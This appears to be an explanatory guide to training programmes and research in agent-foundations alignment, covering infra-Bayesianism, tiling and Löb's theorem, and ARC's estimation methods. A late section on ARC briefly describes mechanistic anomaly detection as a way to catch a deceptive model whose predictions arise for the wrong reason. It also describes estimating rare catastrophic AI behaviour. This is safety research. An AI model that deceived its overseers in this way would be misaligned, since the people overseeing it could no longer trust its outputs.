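The scores are good evidence that participants enjoyed the month and thought it worthwhile, but much weaker evidence of what it changed. The organisers collected the scores themselves, do not report how many of the thirty participants replied, and had no comparison group, such as applicants who had narrowly missed a place. A participant could truthfully report a large effect on their view of alignment even if the new view was worse, and a rating of long-term productivity after one month is a forecast. The number of contacts is more reliable because people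 can count them, and building a network was one of the aims. Even so, many groups that had lived together for a month would still be in touch a month later. The organisers also play down the figures, writing that staring at them for long would tempt AFFINE to optimise for them.

The organisers chose the participants' comments in the retrospective, and all are favourable, but they still show what participants valued. A participant called Xylix liked having time to wander through ideas, whereas similar events had lasted only a day or a weekend. Haru Kim valued being able to think about fundamentals without being asked for immediate output. Sean Herrington, who works at LISA, the London workspace where Iliad teaches, had never been anywhere with so many people who had interesting views on alignment. The criticism comes from people who wrote before the seminar began, such as Mayer, and from the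 rejected applicant.

The organisers had told donors that the project would very likely produce no clearly promising research, even with the full year, so counting papers would not be a fair test either. They hoped for more people who could think about the problem, explain it to governments or found research organisations. It will take a few years to see whether the thirty do any of these things.

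### The second seminar and the missing fellowship

AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and wants to add a longer fellowship and possibly a research retreat. About a month after the first seminar, Bagiński, Hölzer and Julia Persson posted *AFFINE Event-Prep* on Manifund, asking for enough to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months. They would use the time to recruit mentors, follow up with participants and raise money for the event itself. They were also talking to the organisers of PIBBSS about working together.

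The accounts on Manifund show that AFFINE received $10,000 for this work in the summer of 2026 and later withdrew it. The first seminar's budget was about 18 times as large, so the second needs more money, some of which may come from an earlier grant. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design*, an entry in a database of grants, records $79,000 for AFFINE from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. It is unclear whether any of this went to the seminar, since the organisers told donors early on that they had raised nothing.

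A full fellowship for about ten people would have added about $1.4 million to the cost of the first seminar, and a minimal version about $60,000. The organisers estimated that the seminar alone would provide 44% of the value of the whole programme, and the seminar with a minimal fellowship 70%, although plex later conceded that the 70% figure was too optimistic about a very tight budget. The first seminar ran without a fellowship, so by the organisers' own estimate its participants got less than half of what they had hoped to provide. Benson-Tilsen had expected that people would need several years to learn how to approach alignment, and that much of what they gained in a month might be wasted without longer support. Until AFFINE can pay for its fellowship, participants will have to find that support elsewhere, for instance with Kosoy, who sets her own problems for beginners.

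## Set projects on infra-Bayesianism under Vanessa Kosoy

The organisers of AFFINE worried that newcomers adopt an existing framework too early. Vanessa Kosoy, who mentored at their seminar, starts newcomers with a framework and a set project within it. They study the learning-theoretic agenda, join her for a summer through a fellowship, choose a topic from her list and write it up rigorously. Kosoy teaches and mentors them, and the fellowship pays for the summer. Applicants must already know the graduate-level mathematics required.

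Kosoy leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) and is a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, where she is doing the same research for her thesis. The other member of CORAL is Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy writes that the group aims to develop a theory that could be used to prove, under clearly stated assumptions, that a method of aligning an AI works. CORAL currently studies how learners can exploit the fact that the world is built from simpler parts, how agents can reason about their own reasoning, and how several agents can learn about one another.

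### What to read first

Kosoy published her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* in 2023, after more and more people asked her for one. She warns that she has not read every book on it cover to cover and that better sources may exist. She still uses it with her fellows and keeps it more or less up to date.

The general mathematics part lists eight textbooks, most with recommended chapters. It opens with Goldreich's *Computational Complexity*, on what a computer can do with limited time and memory, because the agenda is about agents that must run on real machines. Kreyszig's introduction to functional analysis and Durrett's probability textbook cover concepts used in most infra-Bayesian theorems, such as distances between distributions and limits of sequences. The other books cover lambda calculus, tree automata, information theory, game theory and category theory.

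The part on AI theory covers what a learner can be sure of achieving. It begins with Markov decision processes (the machine that breaks down in the Iliad exercise is a small example). It then moves on to statistical learning theory and bandit problems, where a gambler must decide how long to try each of several slot machines with unknown payouts. It also includes Hutter's book on AIXI. A subsection on reinforcement learning adds six research papers, several of which prove bounds on regret, the reward a learner loses compared with someone who knew the environment from the start.

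The agent foundations readings come last, starting with *Functional Decision Theory* by Yudkowsky and Soares, then *Embedded Agency*, and then the agenda itself and infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. Working through everything in this order could take years. A mathematics graduate who mainly wants to understand infra-Bayesianism could probably start with Kreyszig, Durrett and the chapters on bandits, and read the rest when a project requires it.

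Several introductions have appeared since the list. *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* (Petillo, 2023) explains the goals of the agenda to relative beginners. Kosoy's overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), sets out the problems, the insights so far and the directions she sees for further research. Her *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* (2024) are recordings of classes she gave to her fellows. They have poor sound and leave out agents that reason about their own reasoning, as well as infra-Bayesian physicalism, the basis of her proposed method for getting an AI to learn and act on its user's values.

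The best place to start on infra-Bayesianism itself is Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. It suits readers who are used to proofs, though Gelb puts the proofs in separate posts. The first part explains the motivation and the second reviews ordinary reinforcement learning. The third replaces single distributions with sets of them, and the fourth applies the same idea to Markov decision processes. The fifth deals with puzzles such as Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice. Appel and Kosoy now recommend Gelb's sequence over their own 2020 posts, which begin with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The older posts use obsolete notation, but some of their results appear nowhere else.

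*An elementary introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* is meant for readers with less mathematics, at roughly the level of a high-school probability class. It has exercises with answers, though some answers are still missing. *Untangling Infrabayesianism* is a more technical companion. Both are explainers, which present existing research more clearly than the original texts did, and Kosoy's fellows usually write something similar.

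### A coin whose bias nobody knows

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. A Bayesian would spread probability over that range, while an infra-Bayesian treats the whole set of distributions as a single hypothesis and has no opinion about which of them is more likely. Such a set is a *credal set* if it is closed (here, it contains its end points) and convex (it contains every mixture of its members).

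The agent judges an action by the worst distribution in the set. If C is the credal set, then

value of an action = the minimum, over all P in C, of the action's expected payoff under P

and the agent chooses the action with the highest value. Now offer it a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. If the chance of heads is p, the expected payoff is also p, and the smallest p in the set is 0.3. The ticket is therefore worth 0.3, and the agent prefers a sure payment of 0.4. A Bayesian who considers every p in the range equally likely averages them, values the ticket at 0.5 and takes it.

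A ticket that pays 1 on tails is also worth 0.3, because the chance of tails could be as low as 0.3. But the two tickets together pay 1 however the coin lands, so the pair is worth 1, more than the sum of their separate values, 0.6. The agent would refuse to pay 0.4 for either ticket alone but would pay 0.8 for both. For the Bayesian, each ticket is worth 0.5 and the pair is worth 1, so the values add up.

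Under this rule, the two conditions on credal sets have no drawback. A mixture of two distributions has an expected payoff between theirs, so adding mixtures to the set cannot make the worst case worse. Including the end points ensures that there is a worst distribution to plan for.

The agent can still learn, because it can hold several credal sets as rival hypotheses. Suppose the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.5 under one hypothesis and between 0.5 and 0.7 under another. If 640 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, the agent can practically discard the lower range, under which it would expect about 500 heads at most. Under the upper range, the heads ticket is worth at least 0.5, so the agent now prefers it to the sure 0.4. Much of the theory is about when such learning lets the agent eventually do about as well as if it had known from the start which hypothesis held.

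### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

Emmy, the agent in *Embedded Agency* who is part of the world she models, cannot have a hypothesis that describes that world exactly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the first part of Gelb's sequence, shows what can go wrong for a Bayesian in this position. In Gelb's example, a Bayesian watches a coin, assumes that the tosses are independent with some fixed bias, and initially considers every bias equally likely. It then gives heads on the next toss a probability of (heads so far + 1) divided by (tosses so far + 2).

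If the coin alternates between heads and tails, this prediction settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is the best that any fixed bias can do. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the first 15 tosses the agent has seen 5 heads and 10 tails, so it gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 0.65. But the next 16 tosses are all heads. After those, it gives heads a probability of about 0.67, and the next 32 tosses are all tails. More data never fixes the error, because the runs that the agent gets wrong keep doubling in length.

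An infra-Bayesian agent can have hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a coin might land heads on every even-numbered toss, while a process too complex for the agent to model decides the odd ones. The agent can still use the set of all distributions under which the even tosses land heads as a hypothesis. This set is easy to describe and contains the true distribution. An agent with this hypothesis will bet on heads for the even tosses and won't bet on the odd ones.

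In Gelb's other example, Bob faces an opponent called Omega, a very good predictor that can ask him either of two yes-or-no questions. Bob thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and that the two answers are independent. He may refuse to bet, but if he bets, he wins $1.10 when he is right and loses $1 when he is wrong. He therefore expects to gain five cents on average. But he has only a one in four chance of being right about both questions, and otherwise Omega foresees his mistake and asks a question he will get wrong. Bob therefore loses three times out of four, for an average loss of 47.5 cents a round. He keeps finding the offer attractive as long as he assumes that his bet does not influence the true answer. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega chooses its question. For any bet she might make, her set of distributions includes one in which Omega chooses against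 her, so betting has a negative value and she declines.

One commenter questioned the premise that an agent must be able to simulate the world to learn about it. In the commenter's example, a learner knows that a hidden function gives either the size of the largest group of mutually connected points in a network or the size of the largest group with no connections. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can find out which function it is by asking for its value on a network where every point is connected to every other. The first function would give the total number of points, and the second would give 1. Someone replied that this was true but that such cases were contrived. A class of hypotheses that people could write down and a machine could learn is very unlikely to include an exact description of the universe.

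A more damaging worry among sceptics is that useful credal sets might have to be almost as detailed as full descriptions. The even-toss hypothesis works because the coin has a simple regularity to find. If the only manageable hypothesis is that anything can happen, an agent that plans for the worst case will refuse every risk, which is safe but gets nothing done. The agenda still has to show, among other things, that the real world has enough simple partial regularities.

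### Who can apply

Kosoy took applications for 2026 through the PIBBSS summer fellowship, which brings researchers from many disciplines into AI safety. The fellowship ran from June to September in London and paid $4,000 a month plus housing support. Applications closed on 14 January.

Her requirements are the highest of the routes so far. She says the typical applicant is a PhD student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. She requires a strong mathematical background and experience of mathematical research, "including proving non-trivial original theorems", but not a PhD. The research requirement rules out many people who could get into the Iliad Intensive, since a bachelor's degree in mathematics often involves no original theorems. She also strongly prefers applicants with experience of academic writing, such as a paper or preprint, and wants them to be at least considering alignment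 research as a long-term career. Knowing the subjects on her reading list is a bonus. PIBBSS may apply its own criteria too.

The fellowship replaced a programme Kosoy had wanted to run herself. *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* (Kosoy, February 2025) invited applications for two to four places from the end of May to the end of August. Applicants would sit a test with several mathematical problems. Those admitted would receive a stipend, a weekly video call with her, text contact in between and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. She later wrote that interest had been modest and asked people who had decided against applying why. Lack of funding prevented the programme from running, and she pointed applicants to PIBBSS instead. The 2026 call for applications did not specify how many hours of her time a fellow would get, so future applicants may want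 to ask whether the weekly video call is still offered.

### From a list of topics to a write-up

Kosoy gives her fellows a list of projects, and they choose one to work on alone or in a group. In a typical project, they take an idea from the agenda, often one that exists only as a sketch, and write it up as a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. The post has to explain the idea in more detail or with more rigor than anyone has so far, and may prove some basic results that later work will need.

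Kosoy added examples after a reader asked to see the list of projects before putting time into an application. They include learning when rules other than the worst-case one can be used with credal sets, agents that reason about their own reasoning, and selection theorems, which show that any system that does well at a certain kind of task must have a certain structure.

A set project largely shields newcomers from the field's lack of success criteria. A fellow asked to make a sketch precise knows roughly when the work is done, and has a mentor who knows the sketch better than anyone. But the fellow gets less practice at finding questions and choosing definitions. The result is also worth most to people who believe in the agenda. Kosoy calls it the "last best chance" for solving technical alignment, but few other researchers in the field have made it their main work.

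### String machines

Kosoy names five earlier projects, all by fellows she supervised at MATS, to show the level she expects. Ali Cataltepe, a fellow in winter 2024, worked on a problem about automata. An automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and changes its internal state as it goes. Theorists often use automata as an agent's hypotheses about its environment, but the time needed to learn an automaton usually grows with its number of states, which can be enormous even when the automaton is easy to describe.

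An automaton that checks whether a letter occurs an even number of times in a string needs two states, even and odd. To check this for each of 20 letters, it needs one state for every combination, which is 2²⁰, or more than a million, although the rule fits in one sentence. A learner whose running time depends on the number of states treats this simple environment as a very complicated one.

*Time complexity for deterministic string machines* (Çataltepe and Kosoy, 2024) builds large automata out of small ones so that the description stays close in size to the rule. It uses category theory, which studies arrows that can be joined end to end, like letters in a string. More general arrows have several inputs and outputs, and mathematicians draw them as boxes connected by wires in string diagrams. A component of a string machine reads one diagram and, guided by its internal state, assembles another.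 A string machine can itself be drawn as a diagram, so one machine can build another and run it. This allows computations that need more than a fixed amount of memory.

The main results concern how fast all this grows. Çataltepe and Kosoy give every diagram a size, and prove that for suitable components with finitely many output states

size of output ≤ a × size of main input + b × size of largest other input + c

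where a, b and c are fixed numbers for each component. It follows that in any fixed machine that doesn't build other machines, the total amount of material the components have to read grows only in proportion to the input. They use this total as a stand-in for running time.

Long chains are more dangerous. If each component doubles its input, 30 of them in a row multiply it by more than a billion. Çataltepe and Kosoy prove that growth stays polynomial in the number of components, N, under three conditions: the multiplying factors stay below a fixed limit, the amounts added grow at most polynomially, and the number of components that multiply at all grows no faster than the logarithm of N. The last condition limits the effect of repeated doubling. Ten doubling components in a chain of 1,000 multiply the input by 1,024, and 20 in a chain of a million multiply it by about a million, so the total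 factor is about N in both cases.

They also found that a string machine with finitely many states, and without the ability to build others, cannot recognise a palindrome by comparing a string with its reverse letter by letter. It reads the two strings independently and can compare only the states it has reached at the end.

The paper covers only deterministic machines. It leaves open how to measure a machine's description so that the measure limits running time when machines build and run other machines. Kosoy still listed string machines as a topic in 2025, so a later fellow could have continued the work. MATS counts only three citations of the paper, which is not surprising for a first step in a programme with so few researchers.

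### Haggling between learning agents

Another MATS fellow expanded one of Kosoy's drafts into *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post about agents that play the same game against each other repeatedly. If Alice and Bob are equally complex, Alice cannot hold an exact model of every way Bob might behave, so her hypotheses may not include the true Bob, just as Emmy's may not include the true world.

In the proposed algorithm, each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others will play, some of which describe the others' behaviour only partly. The agent discards any hypothesis that its experience has contradicted. From those left, it takes the ones under which it can get the highest reward and picks one at random according to its prior. It plays the best strategy for that hypothesis until experience contradicts it, then repeats the process with the remaining hypotheses. The list always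 includes the hypothesis that anything can happen, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the post calls this haggling. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each agent first tries its most attractive hypothesis, that the other will cooperate while it defects, so both defect and both hypotheses fail. The agents then try slightly less greedy hypotheses, in which they exploit the other only some of the time, and these fail too. Their demands fall until both can be met, for instance at 2 each. An agent with far fewer greedy hypotheses than its opponent lowers its demands sooner and may get the worse deal.

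Two results have proofs. The first is that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent's long-run reward is at least what that hypothesis guarantees to an agent that acts well under it. The second extends this to the infinite set of all hypotheses of the same type, by letting the agent consider more of them as it gives more weight to the future.

The more interesting claim, still a conjecture, is that two such agents will either settle close to an outcome that neither could improve on without making the other worse off, or one of them will receive only what it could have secured alone while the other plays its best response. The argument for it is informal, leaves out hypotheses that involve chance, and assumes that no mistake is permanent. That assumption fails against a player who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, since a single experiment with defecting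 ends cooperation for good. With three or more players, coalitions make the problem harder still.

According to a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, the ideas seem novel, though similar to some earlier algorithms, and might be key to understanding how several agents interact, but "the jury is still very much out". In a few months, the project turned a sketch that only a few people could follow into a precise algorithm with two proved guarantees and a conjecture for someone else to work on, which is a respectable result for that amount of time.

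Such a project is still far from the front of the field. *New Paper*, an announcement from April 2025, presents work by Appel and Kosoy that extends a very general theory of regret bounds to infra-Bayesian agents, with bounds not quite as tight as the originals. A fellow who wants to join this work after the summer will need to have read through to the last paper in the reinforcement learning part of Kosoy's reading list, which covers the original theory.

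### What can follow the summer

Kosoy told applicants for 2026 that exceptional fellows might receive a further paid research fellowship at CORAL, depending on funding and other circumstances. Kosoy reported that CORAL had spent about $400,000 in a year, with money from the British research agency ARIA, a donor lottery, MIRI and two other funds. She asked donors on Manifund to pay for a third researcher for about a year but raised nothing.

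Places have been few at every stage. The only number Kosoy has announced is the two to four places she planned for 2025, in a programme that never ran. Neither she nor PIBBSS appears to have published how many fellows she took in 2026, or whether any of them went on to CORAL. Applicants would be wise not to count on the second fellowship and to have another source of money in mind for the autumn.

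PIBBSS is also running its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, according to *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* (2026). Applications closed in July, and it is aimed at fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy, so it is not an obvious substitute. If PIBBSS keeps to its earlier timetable, applications for the next summer fellowship will be due in mid-January 2027. Anyone hoping to work with Kosoy would first need to check that she is mentoring again.

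## The theory streams of the MATS fellowship

Kosoy's earlier fellows worked with her at MATS, where each newcomer joins a stream, a group of fellows under one mentor or team with its own topic and admission criteria. In most streams, fellows run experiments on trained models, but the theory track has a few streams for people who work with definitions and proofs. MATS gives these fellows a mentor and can pay them for more than a year. They need to know a good deal of mathematics already, since MATS does not teach it.

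### From the general application to an offer

Applicants begin with a general application, which takes one or two hours, and choose any number of the seven tracks, one of which is theory. In the second stage, they choose any number of streams and take the tests for their tracks. After a central review, mentors can add further tests, such as a work test, a writing sample or an interview, before they make offers. Applicants must be at least 18 when the programme starts but need no experience of AI safety. They may not use a language model to write any part of the application, except in tests that allow it.

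For the summer 2026 cohort, a language model also screened and graded the applications. MATS's unsigned analysis, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%. Of the 687 people who chose the theory track, 229 reached the mentors' review and 36 received an offer. Since applicants could choose several tracks, some of those 36 offers probably came from streams outside theory. The analysis has no figures for individual streams, so nobody outside MATS can say how hard it is to get a place with a particular theorist.

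Mathematics counted for only 7% of an applicant's combined score in the empirical track, so applicants would not have scored well there on mathematical strength alone.

### Ten weeks and an extension

The autumn 2026 cohort started on 28 September and finishes on 4 December. According to MATS, fellows receive $5,000 a month, and the programme covers housing, meals and travel. Iliad's fellows get $6,000 a month but have to pay for travel and housing out of it, so the MATS package is probably worth more in Berkeley or London, where both programmes run. MATS fellows also have $8,000 a month for computing, which someone doing pen-and-paper theory will hardly use.

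Fellows work 40 hours a week. Besides working with their mentor, most meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when a project stalls. Fellows usually hand in a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end.

The main period of the fellowship lasts ten weeks, which is very little time for theory. MATS expects a paper, a report, a conceptual write-up or a formal result by the end, and AFFINE's organisers think this kind of deadline pushes newcomers towards easy problems. An extension of 6 to 12 months, which pays $7,680 a month ($92,160 for a full year), relieves some of this pressure. But MATS awards extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the work submitted during the main period, so a theorist whose main result is a year away still needs a convincing plan and some early progress.

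In its autumn call for applications, MATS said that over 80% of all fellows receive an extension. It later gave the same figure for fellows who apply for one. In January 2026 it estimated that about 75% of all fellows continued. On any of these figures, most fellows who want an extension get one.

The next cohort runs for 12 weeks from 19 January 2027 and pays $6,400 a month, but applications closed on 6 September. Applications for summer 2026 were open from mid-December to mid-January. If MATS keeps the same schedule, anyone who missed the September deadline has about two months to prepare.

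### The alumni figures

In its first call for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and reported that about 80% of alumni worked in AI safety or security. Ryan Kidd, answering donors' questions for MATS, said the 80% referred to people who had finished before 2025. The call for winter 2027 has the newest figures. It counts 631 alumni and reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. The lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that graduates are doing worse, because the newer figure includes people who have had less time to find a job.

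MATS does not break these figures down for agent foundations. A fellow who spends ten weeks on decision theory and then takes a job testing language models counts towards the 75% just like one who continues with decision theory. A 2025 alumni survey does not separate out agent foundations either. MATS groups the 123 respondents by cohort and warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply.

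The results for one group of fellows on extensions in 2024 are more detailed, though again not specific to theory. Within five months of finishing, 61% worked full-time on AI safety and 17% had not found a job, according to MATS. Three quarters had published something, counting forum posts and code.

### Which streams are agent foundations

In September 2026 the theory track had six streams, and only two of them are clearly agent foundations.

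| Stream | Subject | Agent foundations? | Mentor's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | When people can justifiably trust AI | Yes | One hour alone and two hours in a group each week |
| Multi-agent intelligence | How agents model, threaten and merge with one another | Yes | In person about two days a week |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Explaining what neural networks do from their structure | Partly | At least one hour a week, often two or three |
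| Belief-state geometry | How networks that predict text represent what they have inferred | No | Weekly meetings |
| Conceptual reasoning and acausal interactions | Making AI better at questions whose answers are hard to check | Mostly not | Not given |
| AI welfare | What it takes to be a being whose interests count morally | No | One hour a week online |

ARC's work is only partly agent foundations. It started from eliciting latent knowledge, one of the field's main programmes, but now studies neural networks. The conceptual reasoning stream overlaps with decision theory through its interest in acausal interactions, where agents that cannot affect each other still consider each other's reasoning.

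The multi-agent stream has no required qualifications. Its mentor asks only for very clear and curious thinking, which applicants can show in many ways. These requirements make it formally the most accessible of the six streams, but it is unlikely to be easy to enter because hundreds of people apply for a few places.

The list changes between cohorts. In May 2026 the track had no multi-agent stream, but it did have streams on the mathematics of learning, provable defences for AI systems and collective human reasoning. Demski and ARC were on both lists.

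### Working with Demski

Over ten weeks, a fellow can expect about 10 hours alone with Demski and 20 hours of group meetings, which outside collaborators may attend. Fellows and Demski settle on a topic by the second week, leaving about eight weeks for research. Demski works from Grand Rapids, Michigan, so he would presumably meet fellows in Berkeley by video. One version of MATS's description of his stream, *Abram Demski*, lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE, but Gillen has named him as a member of Resolution's new team. Applicants could ask how much time he will have for fellows.

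Demski estimates an applicant's fit by multiplying their philosophical skill by their mathematical skill, which strongly favors people who are balanced between the two. If both skills were marked out of ten, someone with a 9 and a 1 would score 9, while someone with two 5s would score 25. This is only a rule of thumb, since he also says that someone with excellent depth in just one of the two could be an acceptable fit.

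Fellows must know some probability and expected utility theory and be able to read and write proofs. Demski prefers applicants who know updateless decision theory and, less importantly, logical induction. Logical induction, developed mainly by Garrabrant, is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

Demski defends theory on the grounds that a safety technique is only as good as the argument that it is safe. Experiments on intelligent agents provide weaker support for such an argument, because an agent can break a previously reliable pattern, often on purpose. He therefore studies trust directly, starting with an agent trusting its own later self, which is a simpler case than a person trusting an AI.

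### Why an agent cannot prove its successor sound

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published the first research on tiling in 2013. They studied agents that act only on proofs. Because of Löb's theorem, such an agent cannot in general trust the proofs of a successor with the same axioms. Iliad teaches this obstacle on its agent foundations day.

Let T be the agent's formal system, which includes ordinary arithmetic. The agent cannot predict which action b its successor will take. It knows only that T will have proved the action safe. To rely on that proof, it would have to prove this in T:

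if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.

Write □P for the statement that T proves P. In this notation, Löb's theorem is

if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. Logicians can construct L so that T proves it equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P. Suppose now that T proves □P → P. The following argument can be carried out in T:

1. Assume that L is provable. Then □L → P is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
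2. If L is provable, T can also check that proof, so □L is provable.
3. From these two, P is provable. Since □P → P, P is true.
4. The first three steps amount to a proof of □L → P, which is equivalent to L. So T has proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L, and with □L → P it can prove P.

If P is "b is safe", this means the agent would have to check every action in advance, which removes most of the advantage of having a successor. Demski's fellows need to be able to follow arguments like this one and notice which assumption causes the problem.

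Giving successors weaker axioms helps only for a while. An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a theory T if the agent has an extra axiom saying that whatever T proves is true. But the successor lacks that axiom, so it can approve only a weaker successor, and each generation is weaker than the last.

### The updateless calculation

Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to look for tiling results about agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other.

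Many ordinary agents do not trust their later selves in this sense, as a puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all of this. The policy of paying on tails is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

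dollars, while the policy of refusing is worth nothing. (Demski and his co-authors use $10 and $100, for which the policy is worth $45.)

Before the toss, an agent that wants money would prefer to be one that pays if the coin lands tails. But once an agent updates on seeing tails, it compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses. If it could have, it would have rewritten itself before the toss to make sure it paid, because it doesn't trust its later self to do so. An updateless agent still judges the policy by the probabilities it had before the toss, so it pays and has no reason to rewrite itself.

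One objection is that an agent that has seen tails knows it will gain nothing by paying. Defenders of updateless decision theory accept this, but argue that agents that would pay on tails do better on average because only they receive the money on heads.

### Two theorems about trusting oneself

An agent using UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's first version of the theory, chooses the best action for its current observation. This can fail when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice in between, though it knows which round it is in. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to choose red with probability q, then red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q). Red looks better whenever q is more than two thirds, so the agent may press red both times and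 get only $5. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares whole policies instead, so it presses green twice.

Demski and his co-authors prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself in a fair world, meaning one where the agent's reward depends only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. This is because every self-modifying policy has an equally good alternative without the modification. For example, one robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron to act differently tomorrow, while another could pretend to use the iron and then act in the same new way. Their behaviour is identical, so they do equally well in a fair world.

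The proof is short because UDT 1.1 makes every decision in advance, in one enormous calculation. No earlier self has to trust a later one that it cannot predict, which was the difficulty with the successor. UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, and Demski and colleagues also prove a theorem for it, but they have to assume that the agent never faces a coordination problem like the one with the buttons. They are dissatisfied with this theorem too, since the agent trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" about its own decisions. They then try narrower assumptions, and they describe all the results as mathematical sketches that are still far from providing much practical advice.

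A more realistic agent would also be unsure of the results of calculations it has not finished. Demski reports in *Seeking Collaborators* that Eisenstat has a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. Demski hopes to improve on it considerably, which is why he prefers fellows who know logical induction.

### What Demski's mentees have published

Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, the newcomers who co-wrote *Understanding Trust* with Demski, came through AI Safety Camp rather than MATS. They were two of the four people he mentored there in spring 2025, according to his *Understanding Trust project update*. Demski had drafted the paper in 2024, so they joined an existing project. He has since published *Communication & Trust*, which he calls an incremental improvement. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modification as a special kind of action that always works, while *Communication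 & Trust* gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning.

Demski's MATS stream for summer 2026 does not appear to have led to a publication yet, but the cohort finished only in August, so it is too early to judge the fellows by this. His AI Safety Camp group still meets every week, and anyone interested can ask him to let them join. He has also begun to post recordings of the meetings, which give newcomers who do not get a place at MATS a free way to learn how he thinks.

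Other MATS fellows have published formal work on agency. Two of Kosoy's fellows wrote about string machines and haggling. Influence diagrams map who decides what and with which information, and Foxabbott, Subramani and colleagues extended them to agents that reason about one another's beliefs. Jack Foxabbott was a MATS fellow, but nothing in the publication indicates that he worked in Demski's or ARC's stream.

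### ARC's path from the vault to neural networks

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. A visitor recalls in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that it had a reputation for being unusually theoretical. ARC first worked on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Its report on the problem covered many possible solutions, most of which ARC had given up by 2024.

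One surviving idea was to look at why a model makes a prediction. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault and its cameras, this time with a diamond inside. Normally, a model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to tamper with the cameras, the model makes the same prediction for a different reason. Researchers with a good enough explanation of the normal case could notice that it did not apply this time, even if they did not know how the tampering worked.

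To do this, ARC needed a precise notion of explanation. Its 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* starts from a habit of mathematicians, who treat two quantities as unrelated when they have no reason to think otherwise, and revise their estimate if someone points out a connection. ARC wanted to turn this habit into a method for estimating how a network behaves.

In 2025 it adopted a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes that, for any type of network, some method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same length of time. The method may use an explanation of the network's structure, which can be up to the size of the network and need not make sense to people.

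Detecting when a model does something for the wrong reason has meanwhile become less of a priority. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has managed to turn the hope of detecting this into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He thinks such detection would deal with deceptive models if it worked, but he cannot say how it would work.

### An average without any samples

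Many networks are built from units that compute max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If x follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, what is the average output?

One way to find out is to draw 10,000 values of x, apply the rule and take the average. The output has a standard deviation of about 0.584, so the average has a standard error of 0.584 / √10,000, or about 0.006. A typical answer would be 0.393 or 0.405. Reducing the standard error to 0.00005 would take more than 130 million samples.

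The other way is to calculate. Negative values contribute nothing, so the average is the integral of x times the bell curve from zero to infinity:

∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2) / √(2π) dx = 1 / √(2π) ≈ 0.399

This takes one line and needs no samples. In a network, the next layer adds up many such outputs with positive and negative weights, and the sum again roughly follows a bell curve. One can calculate its mean and variance and repeat the process layer by layer. The approximation is slightly off each time, so ARC's method also tracks the most important ways the true distribution differs from a bell curve.

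ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports how well this works for simple layered networks with random weights. In theory, once the network is wide enough, doubling its width doubles the method's speed advantage over sampling. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, it often took longer to run, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code for the hardware.

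This could matter for safety when estimating the probability of rare events. Suppose that an AI causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in 10¹⁸, so estimating it just by running the AI would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the catastrophe required these three independent conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

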